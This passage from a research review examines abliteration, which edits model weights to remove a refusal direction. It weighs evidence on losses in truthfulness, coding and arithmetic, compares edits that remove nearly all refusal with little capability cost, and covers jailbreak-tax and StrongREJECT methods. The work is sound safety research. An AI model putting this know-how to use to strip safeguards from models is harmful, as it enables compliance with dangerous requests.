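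These overlaps are uncertain because each capability direction is a difference in means, typically from only 10 to 15 prompts on each side. The "coding" direction could also contain whatever else distinguished those few prompts. In one layer of the same model, the capability and style directions together accounted for only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal direction. The rest was either refusal itself or content that the study had no category for.

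Cristofano then compared a standard edit with one that spared the capability and style signals. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither version refused any of the harmful test prompts, but the first-token KL divergence on Wikipedia text was 2.088 after the standard edit and 0.044 after the sparing edit. The sparing edit produced the lower divergence in all five models tested. This suggests that much of the standard edit's effect on predictions for ordinary text was unnecessary for removing refusal. But the study reports no control that subtracts the same number of unrelated directions, so it can't show that sparing capabilities in particular lowered the divergence.

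The evidence on capability is weaker still. The study measures perplexity on mathematics and code, which is only a proxy for solving problems, and reports it only for the original models and the versions with the sparing edit. Without figures for the standard edit, we can't tell whether that edit damaged mathematics or coding. Perplexity on code fell in all five models after the sparing edit, by up to 1.08, but removing refusal probably didn't make them all better programmers. The study supports the claim that an estimated refusal direction contains other content, but not that the model uses this content to reason or write code.

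### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's recognition of harm is distinct from its decision to refuse. They read the residual stream of three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B) at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that close the user's turn. When they left out these markers, Llama-3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%, and the other two models also refused less.

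The most informative requests were the ones the models got wrong, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the residual stream for these requests mostly resembled the stream for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, it resembled the stream for requests with the same outcome, refused or answered.

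Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either to the stream could make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. But the two directions were far from identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2.

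To find out whether the directions did different things, the researchers followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". They then added or subtracted each direction:

| Instruction | Usual answer | Change to the stream | Answer with the harmfulness direction | Answer with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Direction added | Shifts to "Certainly" | Stays "No" |
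| Harmful | Certainly | Direction subtracted | Shifts to "No" | Stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the instruction, but the refusal direction generally did not. One weakness of the test is that "No" also resembles a refusal. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless instructions tended to make the model answer "Certainly", which was wrong. The refusal direction seems to push the answer towards "No" or "Certainly" regardless of the facts, which could hide a smaller effect on the judgement of harm.

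At a cosine of 0.1, removing one direction removes only about 1% of the other, so an edit could stop a model from refusing and leave its recognition of harm almost intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance instead of removing a direction from the weights. The models began to accept harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction barely changed. Arditi and colleagues give anecdotal support from an edited model. They asked an edited Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject, and it named the same three as the original model, though its reasons no longer made sense.

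When an edited model answers a dangerous request, it may therefore still represent the request as dangerous. This would explain why Young (2025) found warnings in many answers from edited models. Whoever runs the model could also use this signal to detect harmful requests. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it identified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Users of an open-weight model could leave out such a detector, like any other filter.

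### Losses on TruthfulQA

Truthfulness is the main test of whether removing refusal damages anything else, because careful edits have reduced it more consistently than any other measure. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, includes a question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum, which many people believe takes seven years to digest.

The scores of all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited fell on this benchmark:

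| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Change in TruthfulQA score (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13, 70 | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama-3 | 8, 70 | −3.4, −2.3 |

The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 points on MMLU. Some of the individual losses are small enough to be noise, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 falling would have been about 1 in 8,000. Models from the same family are related, so this somewhat overstates the evidence. In every family, the larger models lost less. Other abilities may suffer more in models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that such models typically lost 5–30% of their original score on reasoning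 benchmarks.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, lost more than its size would suggest. An edited version with more than 200,000 downloads scored 0.66 points lower than the original on MMLU, which could be noise. It also scored 5.75 points lower on TruthfulQA's MC1, a multiple-choice test with one correct option per question, and 6.87 points lower on MC2, where several options can be correct and the score is the share of probability the model gives to them.

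### Was the edit too crude?

The LessWrong user who ran this test suspected that a careless edit caused the loss. The publisher's script chose a direction by rule of thumb and did not check for side effects. In a follow-up post, *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, the user predicted that about three quarters of the loss would disappear with the more careful selection method that Arditi and colleagues used.

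Careful selection recovered only about 12% of the MC2 loss. The carefully edited model lost 5.02 points on MC1 and 6.16 on MC2, while the published model, retested with the same software, lost 5.75 and 7.02. The 0.86-point difference on MC2 could be noise. The careful edit was also no milder, since the carefully edited model refused none of 39 test prompts and the published model refused 7, although both counts came from keyword matching.

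This is one edit of each kind on one model, but the 13 models in the table also lost truthfulness after careful edits. The choice of direction still matters somewhat, since Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by optimising a direction to limit side effects.

### Knowledge or willingness to say it

*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* examines whether edited models lose knowledge or only give different answers. It is an unreviewed post, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of a language model, so its results need independent confirmation. Its main Qwen model has a divergence of 0.034 from the original model, the same as the carefully edited one above. The two posts probably describe the same edited model, and if so, they are not independent evidence.

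A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal representations was 87.3% accurate before the edit and 86.7% after. Given one true and one false answer to each TruthfulQA question, the model assigned a higher probability to the true answer 49.9% of the time before the edit and 46.3% after, a significant drop. Length, word frequency and fluency explained at most 3% of the variation between questions. The probe could therefore still read information about truth from the model, but the edit had changed which answers the model favoured.

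The change was larger when the models wrote their own answers to 790 questions. An answer counted as containing a falsehood only if a judge model marked it and a second judge agreed.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma | 31.5% | 30.8% |

For Qwen, 115 answers changed from truthful to false and 20 changed from false to truthful. Gemma's results did not change significantly, so the loss may not affect every model. The judges agreed only moderately with human labels (κ = 0.61), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Longer answers also have more room for false details, so part of the increase in false answers could come from models writing more.

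### Sensitive topics, caution and agreeableness

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA includes categories close to topics that models refuse, such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. Their example is a question about why the government lies about alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B denied that the government was lying. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. Correcting a user's false assumption is a mild form of declining a request, and removing refusal could weaken it.

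Some of the false statements that appear after refusal is removed have nothing to do with sensitive topics. In *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited model confidently named the wrong person. The edit seems to have made the model less cautious. This is plausible because Son and colleagues found considerable overlap between the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge.

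Caution and knowledge may be easier to separate in some models than in others. In Llama 3.2 3B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found one signal for whether an attempted answer was correct and another for whether the model would decline to answer. The Qwen3 results fit better with the refusal direction accounting for both. Removing the second signal from Llama could make it guess more often, while leaving it with information about which guesses were wrong.

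The effect can't be entirely due to the model being less willing to decline, because the model cannot decline when it chooses between two given answers. Caution could still affect that choice, because correct answers on TruthfulQA are often cautiously worded ("there is no evidence that...") and the writer's controls did not include such phrases.

A third possibility is that the edit makes models more agreeable. Models score higher on TruthfulQA when they contradict popular beliefs, so a model that agreed more readily would score lower. Zhao and colleagues got wrong "Certainly" answers when they subtracted the refusal direction, which fits this explanation, though subtracting a direction changes a model differently from removing it. A direct test in the unreviewed post was inconclusive.

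One experiment could distinguish these explanations. An evaluator would take factual questions that neither the original nor the edited model refuses, matched in difficulty, and vary the topic, whether an answer is known, and what the user claims to believe. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected result after the edit |
|---|---|
| Closeness to refused topics | Accuracy falls on questions about conspiracies or stereotypes, but not on equally hard questions about cooking or music |
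| Lost caution | The model invents answers to questions that have none, whatever the topic |
| Greater agreeableness | Accuracy falls when the user states a false answer and rises when the user states the true one |
| Crude edit | The loss shrinks with a better-chosen direction that removes as much refusal |

The evaluator would also need to remove random directions, changing the weights by as much as removing the refusal direction does. If truthfulness fell equally, none of the first three explanations would be needed. More than one explanation could also be true, and the mix could differ between models.

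### Decisions on a task without refusals

TruthfulQA does not show whether removing refusal affects judgement on tasks unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Two original models and their edited versions received identical reports on 60 companies for each of 18 weeks and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. Each of the four models answered every case five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

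| Change after the edit | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 pp | +7.4 pp |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than the originals, as Fafuła had predicted in a registration made in advance. The 95% intervals for the difference were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. They treat each week as one observation, because shares tend to move together within a week. The original and edited models saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it.

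The edited models also used fewer words expressing doubt when prompted to criticise their own decisions, which is consistent with a loss of caution. This evidence is weaker because Fafuła finalised the word list only after the run. Stated confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, so the edit did not simply make both models bolder.

Someone who used an edited model for investment advice would get systematically different recommendations than the original would give, and a test with right and wrong answers might not reveal the difference. This isn't a loss of capability in the usual sense, since no version predicted the market better than chance and all followed the required format.

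The study is a draft by one researcher and uses one task in one language. Both edited models came from the publisher of the 27B model above, whose exact procedure is not fully public. The study also had no control with a random direction, so the optimism could come from a crude edit or from any edit of that size. Fafuła also allows that it could reflect general positivity or agreeableness. Rewording the task would help separate agreeableness from optimism. Half of the prompts could ask whether a share will rise and half whether it will fall. A more agreeable model would say yes more often to both questions, while a more optimistic one would say yes more often only to the first.

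## What benchmarks show about stronger edits

If an edit leaves too much refusal, its maker can try a more aggressive one, which changes more of the model. "Aggressive" can mean four different things, and an edit can be aggressive in one sense and mild in another.

### Strength, rank, layers and permitted divergence

- Strength is the number α in the formula for the edit. Doubling α doubles the change to every edited matrix.
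- Rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can alter a matrix's output.
- Coverage is the number of layers that the edit changes. If it skips some, they can write the removed direction back into the residual stream.
- Permitted divergence is the limit that a search sets on how far the edited model may move from the original.

An edit with a higher rank can make a smaller change. A common measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a matrix's entries. For the one-direction edit it equals α‖rᵀW‖, where α is the strength of the edit and ‖rᵀW‖ is the length of the row rᵀW. If this length is 10, removing the direction at full strength makes a change of size 10. An edit that changes the same matrix by 1 along each of 50 perpendicular directions has a size of √50, or about 7.1, which is smaller even though its rank is 50 rather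 than 1.

A limit on divergence constrains the search for an edit, so a looser limit allows a stronger edit but doesn't guarantee one. In Young's 2026 study, one direction-based edit of OLMo-2-32B left 36 refusals on the 100 development prompts whether the limit on first-token KL divergence was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. For the optimised low-rank edit of Qwen3.8-27B, the count fell from 98 to 63 to 21 as the limit rose. The unedited model also refused 98 prompts, so the edit didn't reduce refusals at the tightest limit.

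The searches for direction-based edits varied edit strength and the layers edited together. If one of the resulting models loses capability, the scores don't show whether the strength or the choice of layers caused it. An experiment to find out would have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Why edits need equal remaining refusal

An edit that barely works will usually do little damage, so comparing capability losses alone favours edits that leave refusal in place. Suppose two people each publish an edit of the same model. The narrow edit leaves 40% of harmful requests refused and lowers the average benchmark score by 1 point. The broad edit leaves 5% refused and lowers the score by 3 points. The broad edit looks three times as harmful. An evaluator then makes weaker and stronger versions of both:

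| Harmful requests still refused | Loss from the narrow edit (pp) | Loss from the broad edit (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The broad edit does half as much harm at every level of refusal. The published versions gave the opposite impression because they came from different rows.

Each column is a refusal–capability curve. Comparing edits in one row is enough if the evaluator cares about only one level of refusal. But the curves can cross, so an edit that loses less capability than another when removing over-refusal might lose more when removing nearly all refusal. The steepness of a curve also matters, since removing the last few points of refusal may reduce capability more than removing all the others together.

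Few published results plot capability against refusal as a curve. Young's searches produced full curves of refusal against first-token KL, but the capability benchmarks covered only the version chosen from each search. The KL curves are a poor substitute because first-token KL barely predicted lost capability. The refusal rate of a single edit can also differ by 9 points or more between runs, so comparing edits fairly at the same refusal rate requires several runs of each.

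### Arithmetic after three edits of the same model

The clearest case of a large loss is Yi-1.5-9B in Young's 2025 comparison, which applied three kinds of edit to the model. One came from a search over 50 versions, and the other two, X and Y in the table, were each calculated in a single pass. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

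| Version of Yi-1.5-9B | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.02 | 70.89 | 78.62 |
| Searched edit | 66.46 | 52.08 | 77.08 |
| Single-pass edit X | 67.33 | 72.40 | 77.87 |
| Single-pass edit Y | 67.99 | 70.51 | 78.46 |

The searched edit reduced the model's correct answers on GSM8K by more than a quarter but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.56 points. The 95% intervals for the GSM8K scores are ±2.45 points for the original model and ±2.70 for the edited one, so random variation in the choice of problems can't explain the drop. The changes after the single-pass edits, +1.51 and −0.38 points, are well within the range expected from chance.

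Young also averaged the changes over three models (DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B):

| Edit | MMLU (pp) | GSM8K (pp) | HellaSwag (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched edit | −0.78 | −7.81 | −0.56 |
| Single-pass edit X | −0.61 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Single-pass edit Y | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.08 |

Most of the −7.81 comes from Yi. On the other two models, the searched edit lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 2.3 points, with most of the drop in DeepSeek-7B.

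These averages don't establish that one kind of edit damages capability less than another. Young made each edited model only once, so another run of the search might not have damaged Yi's arithmetic. Young also didn't match the edits on remaining refusal, and the main refusal counts cover only the searched edits. If the single-pass edits left more refusal, part of their advantage came from removing less of it. Young lists a comparison at matched refusal rates as future work.

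### Do refusal and mathematics share circuits?

GSM8K scores varied most across edits and models, so Young suggests that the components that together carry out mathematical reasoning may overlap with the model's representation of refusal.

The strong form of this claim is that nobody can remove refusal without damaging arithmetic. The single-pass edits of Yi are evidence against it only if they removed much of the model's refusal, and the main counts don't show that they did.

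Young's 2026 study gives a better test because it measured refusal and GSM8K for every edited model. It also accepted the final number in any format, so a change in presentation is less likely to be scored as an arithmetic error. In two of the models, an edit removed nearly all refusal with little or no loss in school arithmetic. The optimised edit of Gemma-4-31B lowered refusal from 89.3% to 0.6%, while the GSM8K score rose from 96.6% to 97.0%. A direction-based edit of Qwen2.5-32B lowered refusal from 76.8% to 3.9% and the GSM8K score by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500.

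Two edits of Mistral-Small-2409 left similar refusal rates, 3.7% and 4.9%. The direction-based edit lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2 points and the optimised edit lowered it by 4.0. The difference of 19 problems is suggestive, but it comes from one run of each edit. If the difference is real, the arithmetic loss depended on how the edit removed refusal rather than how much it removed.

Some models may still store refusal and arithmetic close enough together that one edit damages both while another avoids the overlap, and Yi could be one of them. But an edit can also damage arithmetic for reasons unrelated to refusal, for example by disturbing activations that the model uses for everything. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator could bring all three edits of Yi to the same refusal rate, remove random directions with changes of the same size, and read the failed solutions to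 see whether the arithmetic or only the answer format was wrong.

### Which tasks and models lost most

For each of the 42 main edited models in Young's 2026 study, the average score across five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The averages below, calculated from Young's scores, are for each benchmark separately.

| Benchmark | Average change (pp) | Largest loss (pp) | Largest gain (pp) |
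|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 |

In this study, the models' ability to write short programs suffered most, while their arithmetic hardly changed. The 2025 comparison suggested the reverse, but it had no coding test. The newer study also used mostly larger models, which solved 84% to 97% of the GSM8K problems. A model can be somewhat damaged and still solve easy problems, so a harder mathematics test might have revealed more damage.

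The MBPP losses are concentrated in two models, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Without their eight edited versions, the average change on MBPP is only −0.5 points. Each of the four main edits also lowered both models' average capability, by 1.1 to 4.2 points for OLMo-2-32B and 0.5 to 2.8 points for Gemma-4-31B. Olmo-3.1-32B scored slightly higher after each of its four edits. These results don't show that newer models tolerate editing better, because most edits of Olmo-3.1-32B left far more refusal in place, and Gemma-4-31B is the newer model of its pair.

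### Does higher rank cost more?

Across the eight larger models, the optimised edits (rank 50) lowered the average score by 1.3 points, and the direction-based edits (rank up to six) lowered it by 0.4. But the models refused only 13% of harmful prompts on average after the optimised edits, compared with 39% after the direction-based edits, so the drops in score mix the two effects, as in the invented example.

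In five of the ten models, the optimised edit and one of the direction-based edits happened to leave amounts of refusal within 2.5 points of each other. The table compares the closest pair for each of these models.

| Model | Refusal left, direction-based | Capability change (pp) | Refusal left, optimised | Capability change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.9% | 0.0 | 6.1% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.0% | −0.6 | 40.4% | −1.3 |
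| Mistral-Small-2409 | 3.7% | +0.3 | 4.9% | −2.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0% | +0.2 | 4.2% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.0% | −0.5 | 18.9% | −1.6 |

The rank-50 edit reduced capability more in all five matched pairs. If the two kinds of edit were equally harmful, this would happen about 3% of the time. However, most of the individual gaps are small enough to be noise, and the pairs were chosen after the fact. The comparison gives modest support to the idea that higher rank reduces capability slightly more at the same level of refusal. It doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the optimised edits also had a different objective and the search explored different settings for them.

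Among the direction-based edits, those that remove several directions lowered the average score over the eight larger models by 0.4 points, and the plain one-direction edits lowered it by 0.5. At these low ranks, removing more directions did not visibly lower scores further, though again the edits left different amounts of refusal.

Other results for removing several directions are mixed. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Winninger removed several refusal directions from each model and let the models reason in full on MMLU. Qwen3-8B kept its score, but Qwen3-14B's fell. Winninger could not explain the drop and said it might be a limitation of the method. When Nguyen and colleagues removed a single direction from Qwen3-14B, its MMLU score didn't fall, but they limited its answers to four tokens. The difference could come from the extra directions, the way Winninger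 found them, or the longer answers.

### Five edits of Gemma-4-31B

In addition to the 42, Young tested a stronger version of one direction-based edit on four models. Each attention and MLP block in these models rescales its output before adding it to the residual stream. After the ordinary edit, this rescaling lets part of the removed direction back in. The stronger version corrects for this.

In Gemma-4-31B, the correction lowered refusal by a further 19.9 points but left the average benchmark score 21.4 points below the original model's. HumanEval fell by 53.0 points, from about 152 solved problems out of 164 to about 65. MBPP fell by 33.6 points, IFEval by 10.4 and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. These figures and the average imply that GSM8K barely changed, so an evaluator who tested only arithmetic would have missed the largest loss in the study.

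The original Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the harmful prompts. With the corrected version, there are five edits of this model to compare:

| Edit | Refusal left | Average capability change (pp) | Capability lost per 10 points of refusal removed (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 90.1% | −1.2 | No refusal removed |
| Several directions | 67.8% | −2.8 | 1.3 |
| One direction, adjusted to spare harmless content | 40.4% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
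| The adjusted edit, corrected for rescaling | 20.5% | −21.4 | 3.1 |
| Optimised, rank 50 | 0.6% | −2.2 | 0.2 |

The capability lost per point of refusal removed (last column) varied widely between edits. The corrected edit lost more than ten times as much per point as the optimised edit, which removed more refusal. The several-direction edit lost slightly more capability than the optimised edit and left about two thirds of the prompts refused. The plain one-direction edit removed no refusal and may have reduced capability.

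Each row comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable, but a 21-point loss is far too large to be ordinary noise.

Results on OLMo-2-32B suggest that capability loss can also rise steeply as refusal approaches zero. The adjusted edit lowered refusal from 83.2% to 3.6% and reduced capability by 1.4 points. With the correction, refusal fell another 3.1 points, to about 0.5%, but the total capability loss grew to 8.1 points, with a 19.2-point drop on MBPP. These are only two measurements, and a different edit might have removed the remaining refusal with less loss.

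Some of the eight published edits that Young tested removed refusal almost completely with little loss of capability. By WildGuard's labels, the eight edited models refused 6.4% of the harmful prompts on average, compared with 31.5% for the 42 main models. The four that refused less than Young's best versions kept their average scores within 1 point of the originals'. One of them, an edit of Olmo-3.1-32B, refused only 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for the best of Young's own main edits. Published edits probably lose less capability than the average attempt, since people who edit models have reason to publish the attempts that worked and discard the broken ones.

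The capability a model loses when refusal is removed depends on the edit used. The minimum loss for a model is the loss caused by the least harmful edit that removes a given amount of refusal. Nobody can test every edit, so each measured loss is only an upper bound on that minimum. A large loss after one edit therefore gives a defender little assurance that the model's capability depends on its refusal, because another edit may remove as much refusal with less loss.

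### Larger losses in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models and compared their scores on three hard tests before and after the edit. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and BBEH Mini has 460 varied reasoning problems.

The edited models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score. For a model that had solved 60% of the problems, that would be 3 to 18 percentage points.

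The individual losses are uncertain, especially on AIME. If a model solves half of the 30 problems and attempts each once, the standard error is 9 points, so the 95% interval is about 18 points either way. A 30% relative loss, or four or five fewer problems solved, is within that range. The corresponding standard errors are about 3.6 points for GPQA Diamond and 2.3 for BBEH Mini. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one result. If every score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least ten of the 12 would have fallen only about 2% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because each model contributes three related results.

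The same intervention removed most of the refusal. The first two columns below cover 487 test prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if its responses scored below 0.4 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of chains of thought that didn't finish within the token limit, measured on 24 harmful prompts.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Unfinished before | Unfinished after |
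|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

The share of unfinished answers rose by at most about 2 points. A similar increase on the benchmarks would explain only a small part of a 5–30% loss. But competition problems take longer to work through than most harmful requests, so the share of unfinished solutions could have risen more on those problems.

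Yamaguchi and colleagues take the losses as evidence of partial entanglement between refusal and general capability. Three other features of the experiment could also have made them larger than Young's:

- Small errors may have accumulated over the long chains of thought, which Young's 2026 scores can't show because reasoning was off.
- The researchers estimated the direction from every token of the chain of thought, comparing prompts that the models refused with prompts that they answered. Such an average may pick up how a model reasons as well as whether it refuses.
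- They chose the layer that removed the most refusal while most outputs stayed coherent and complete. Young capped the divergence on harmless prompts, so the reasoning models may have received a more aggressive edit in that sense.

Testing an edited model and its original on the same problems, with reasoning on and off, would isolate the effect of long reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B would suit this test because it supports both modes and Young has already measured it with reasoning off.

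### Large models, mixtures of experts and agents

Young warns that the results of his 2026 study may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models or to larger models. The ten models he tested are all dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights, and the largest has about 32 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Many of the largest open-weight models work this way.

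Gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the same direction from each of its experts separately. When they estimated the direction from the chain of thought, the model failed to finish its reasoning 4.1% of the time. When they estimated it from the end of the prompt, that rose to 39.9%, and some of the reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The benchmark scores come from the milder, chain-of-thought edit. In the three dense models, the end-of-prompt direction left at most 1.4% unfinished. We can't tell from one mixture-of-experts model whether the expert structure caused the difference, because gpt-oss-20b also had different safety training, in which it learned to reason about a written policy before answering.

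Arditi and colleagues edited models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and their MMLU scores barely changed. This early result is still the main evidence that removing refusal does little harm to the capability of large dense models, but MMLU would not have detected the kind of coding loss that Young found in Gemma-4-31B.

None of the benchmarks in these studies tests a model as an agent that uses tools and acts on the results over many steps. The coding losses are the most relevant warning for such work, because agents often write and run programs. An evaluator could give the original and edited models the same harmless jobs, such as fixing a fault in a small codebase, and count how many each completes. The evaluator should test several edited versions that leave different amounts of refusal, to show how the number of completed jobs changes as more refusal is removed.

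## Whether a model that answers can also do the task

General benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K consist of questions that the original model was willing to answer. An unchanged score on them doesn't show how well an edited model handles requests it used to refuse. The estimated refusal direction can also encode part of the subject matter of harmful requests, so removing it could reduce the model's ability on those subjects more than on school arithmetic.

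*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it is difficult to test an edited model directly on the requests the original refused. First, a fluent answer to a dangerous question can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. Second, there is no baseline, because the original model didn't answer. If the edited model answers badly, the evaluator can't tell whether the edit damaged it or the original would have done no better.

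### Scoring willingness and quality together

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of 313 harmful requests with a scoring method that combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because many jailbreaks seemed less effective than claimed. When they tried to reproduce one reported to succeed 43% of the time on GPT-4, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

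A judge model gives each response a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The value of "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the software rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A response rated 4 for specific (0.75) and 2 for convincing (0.25) scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated 1 on both.

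To check the scores, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models. StrongREJECT differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average. A keyword search for refusals differed by 0.580, mostly because it gave full marks to useless answers. For 17 jailbreaks ranked by effectiveness, StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The keyword search's correlation was −0.39, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

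An average StrongREJECT score, like an ordinary test score, mixes refusal with inability. A model that refuses half the requests and answers the rest perfectly scores 0.5, and so does a model that answers everything at half quality.

A convincing answer can also be false, and the formula has no separate term for correctness. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easier to check, but a high score gives little information about tasks that require rare expertise. JADES, a newer method from *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores each answer. This should make missing steps easier to spot, but a judge that lacks the correct answer can still accept a wrong one.

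### Refusal of questions with known answers

Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers, taken from school and competition mathematics and a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They fine-tuned some Llama 3.1 models to refuse one of these subjects and used the system prompt to tell others to refuse it. They also reworded mathematics problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, refused most of them because of its existing safety training.

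Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse mathematics did not noticeably harm its other abilities. The model scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions from MMLU before the fine-tuning and 84.6% afterwards.

They then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and measured the "jailbreak tax":

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the share of questions the model answered correctly before it learned to refuse, and J is the share of correct answers among those it gave after the attack. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. One attack produced a tax of 91% on this model, which means only about 8.5% of the answers it gave after the attack were correct.

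Attacks in which a second language model rewrote the request caused the largest losses of accuracy in the study, up to 92%. Adding an instruction that cancelled the instruction to refuse caused no loss. Fine-tuning, the only attack that changed the weights, largely preserved accuracy. The loss was not clearly related to how often an attack succeeded, the size of the model or the difficulty of the mathematics. On the reworded problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time.

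The 92% figure therefore doesn't measure the capability lost by removing refusal, because it comes from rewritten requests, which may confuse the model or change the question. Editing the weights leaves the request unchanged. But the good result for fine-tuning doesn't show that other weight changes preserve capability. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers in the refused subject, which could have restored or improved the model's skill as well as reducing refusals. They did not test abliteration or any other method of removing a refusal direction.

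The same design would work for abliteration. An evaluator could train a model to refuse mathematics questions, remove the refusal with an edit, and compare the model's mathematics performance before the training and after the edit. Both versions should answer the same questions, because J covers only the questions that the model answered. If an edit restored answers mainly to easy questions, the tax would look too small. Refusal newly trained on one subject might also be easier to remove than the refusal a developer adds during post-training.

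### Success on a task the models had refused

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) measured task success after abliteration. They wanted training data for tools that detect security flaws, so they asked three Qwen2.5-Coder models to add one specified flaw to each of 70 safe Python programs. Fifty of the programs were short, and 20 were longer web applications. Each model tried every program three times. Three automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the tools flagged.

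| Model size and programs | Refused before | Refused after | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, longer | 0.0% | 1.7% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, short | 6.7% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, longer | 73.3% | 0.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
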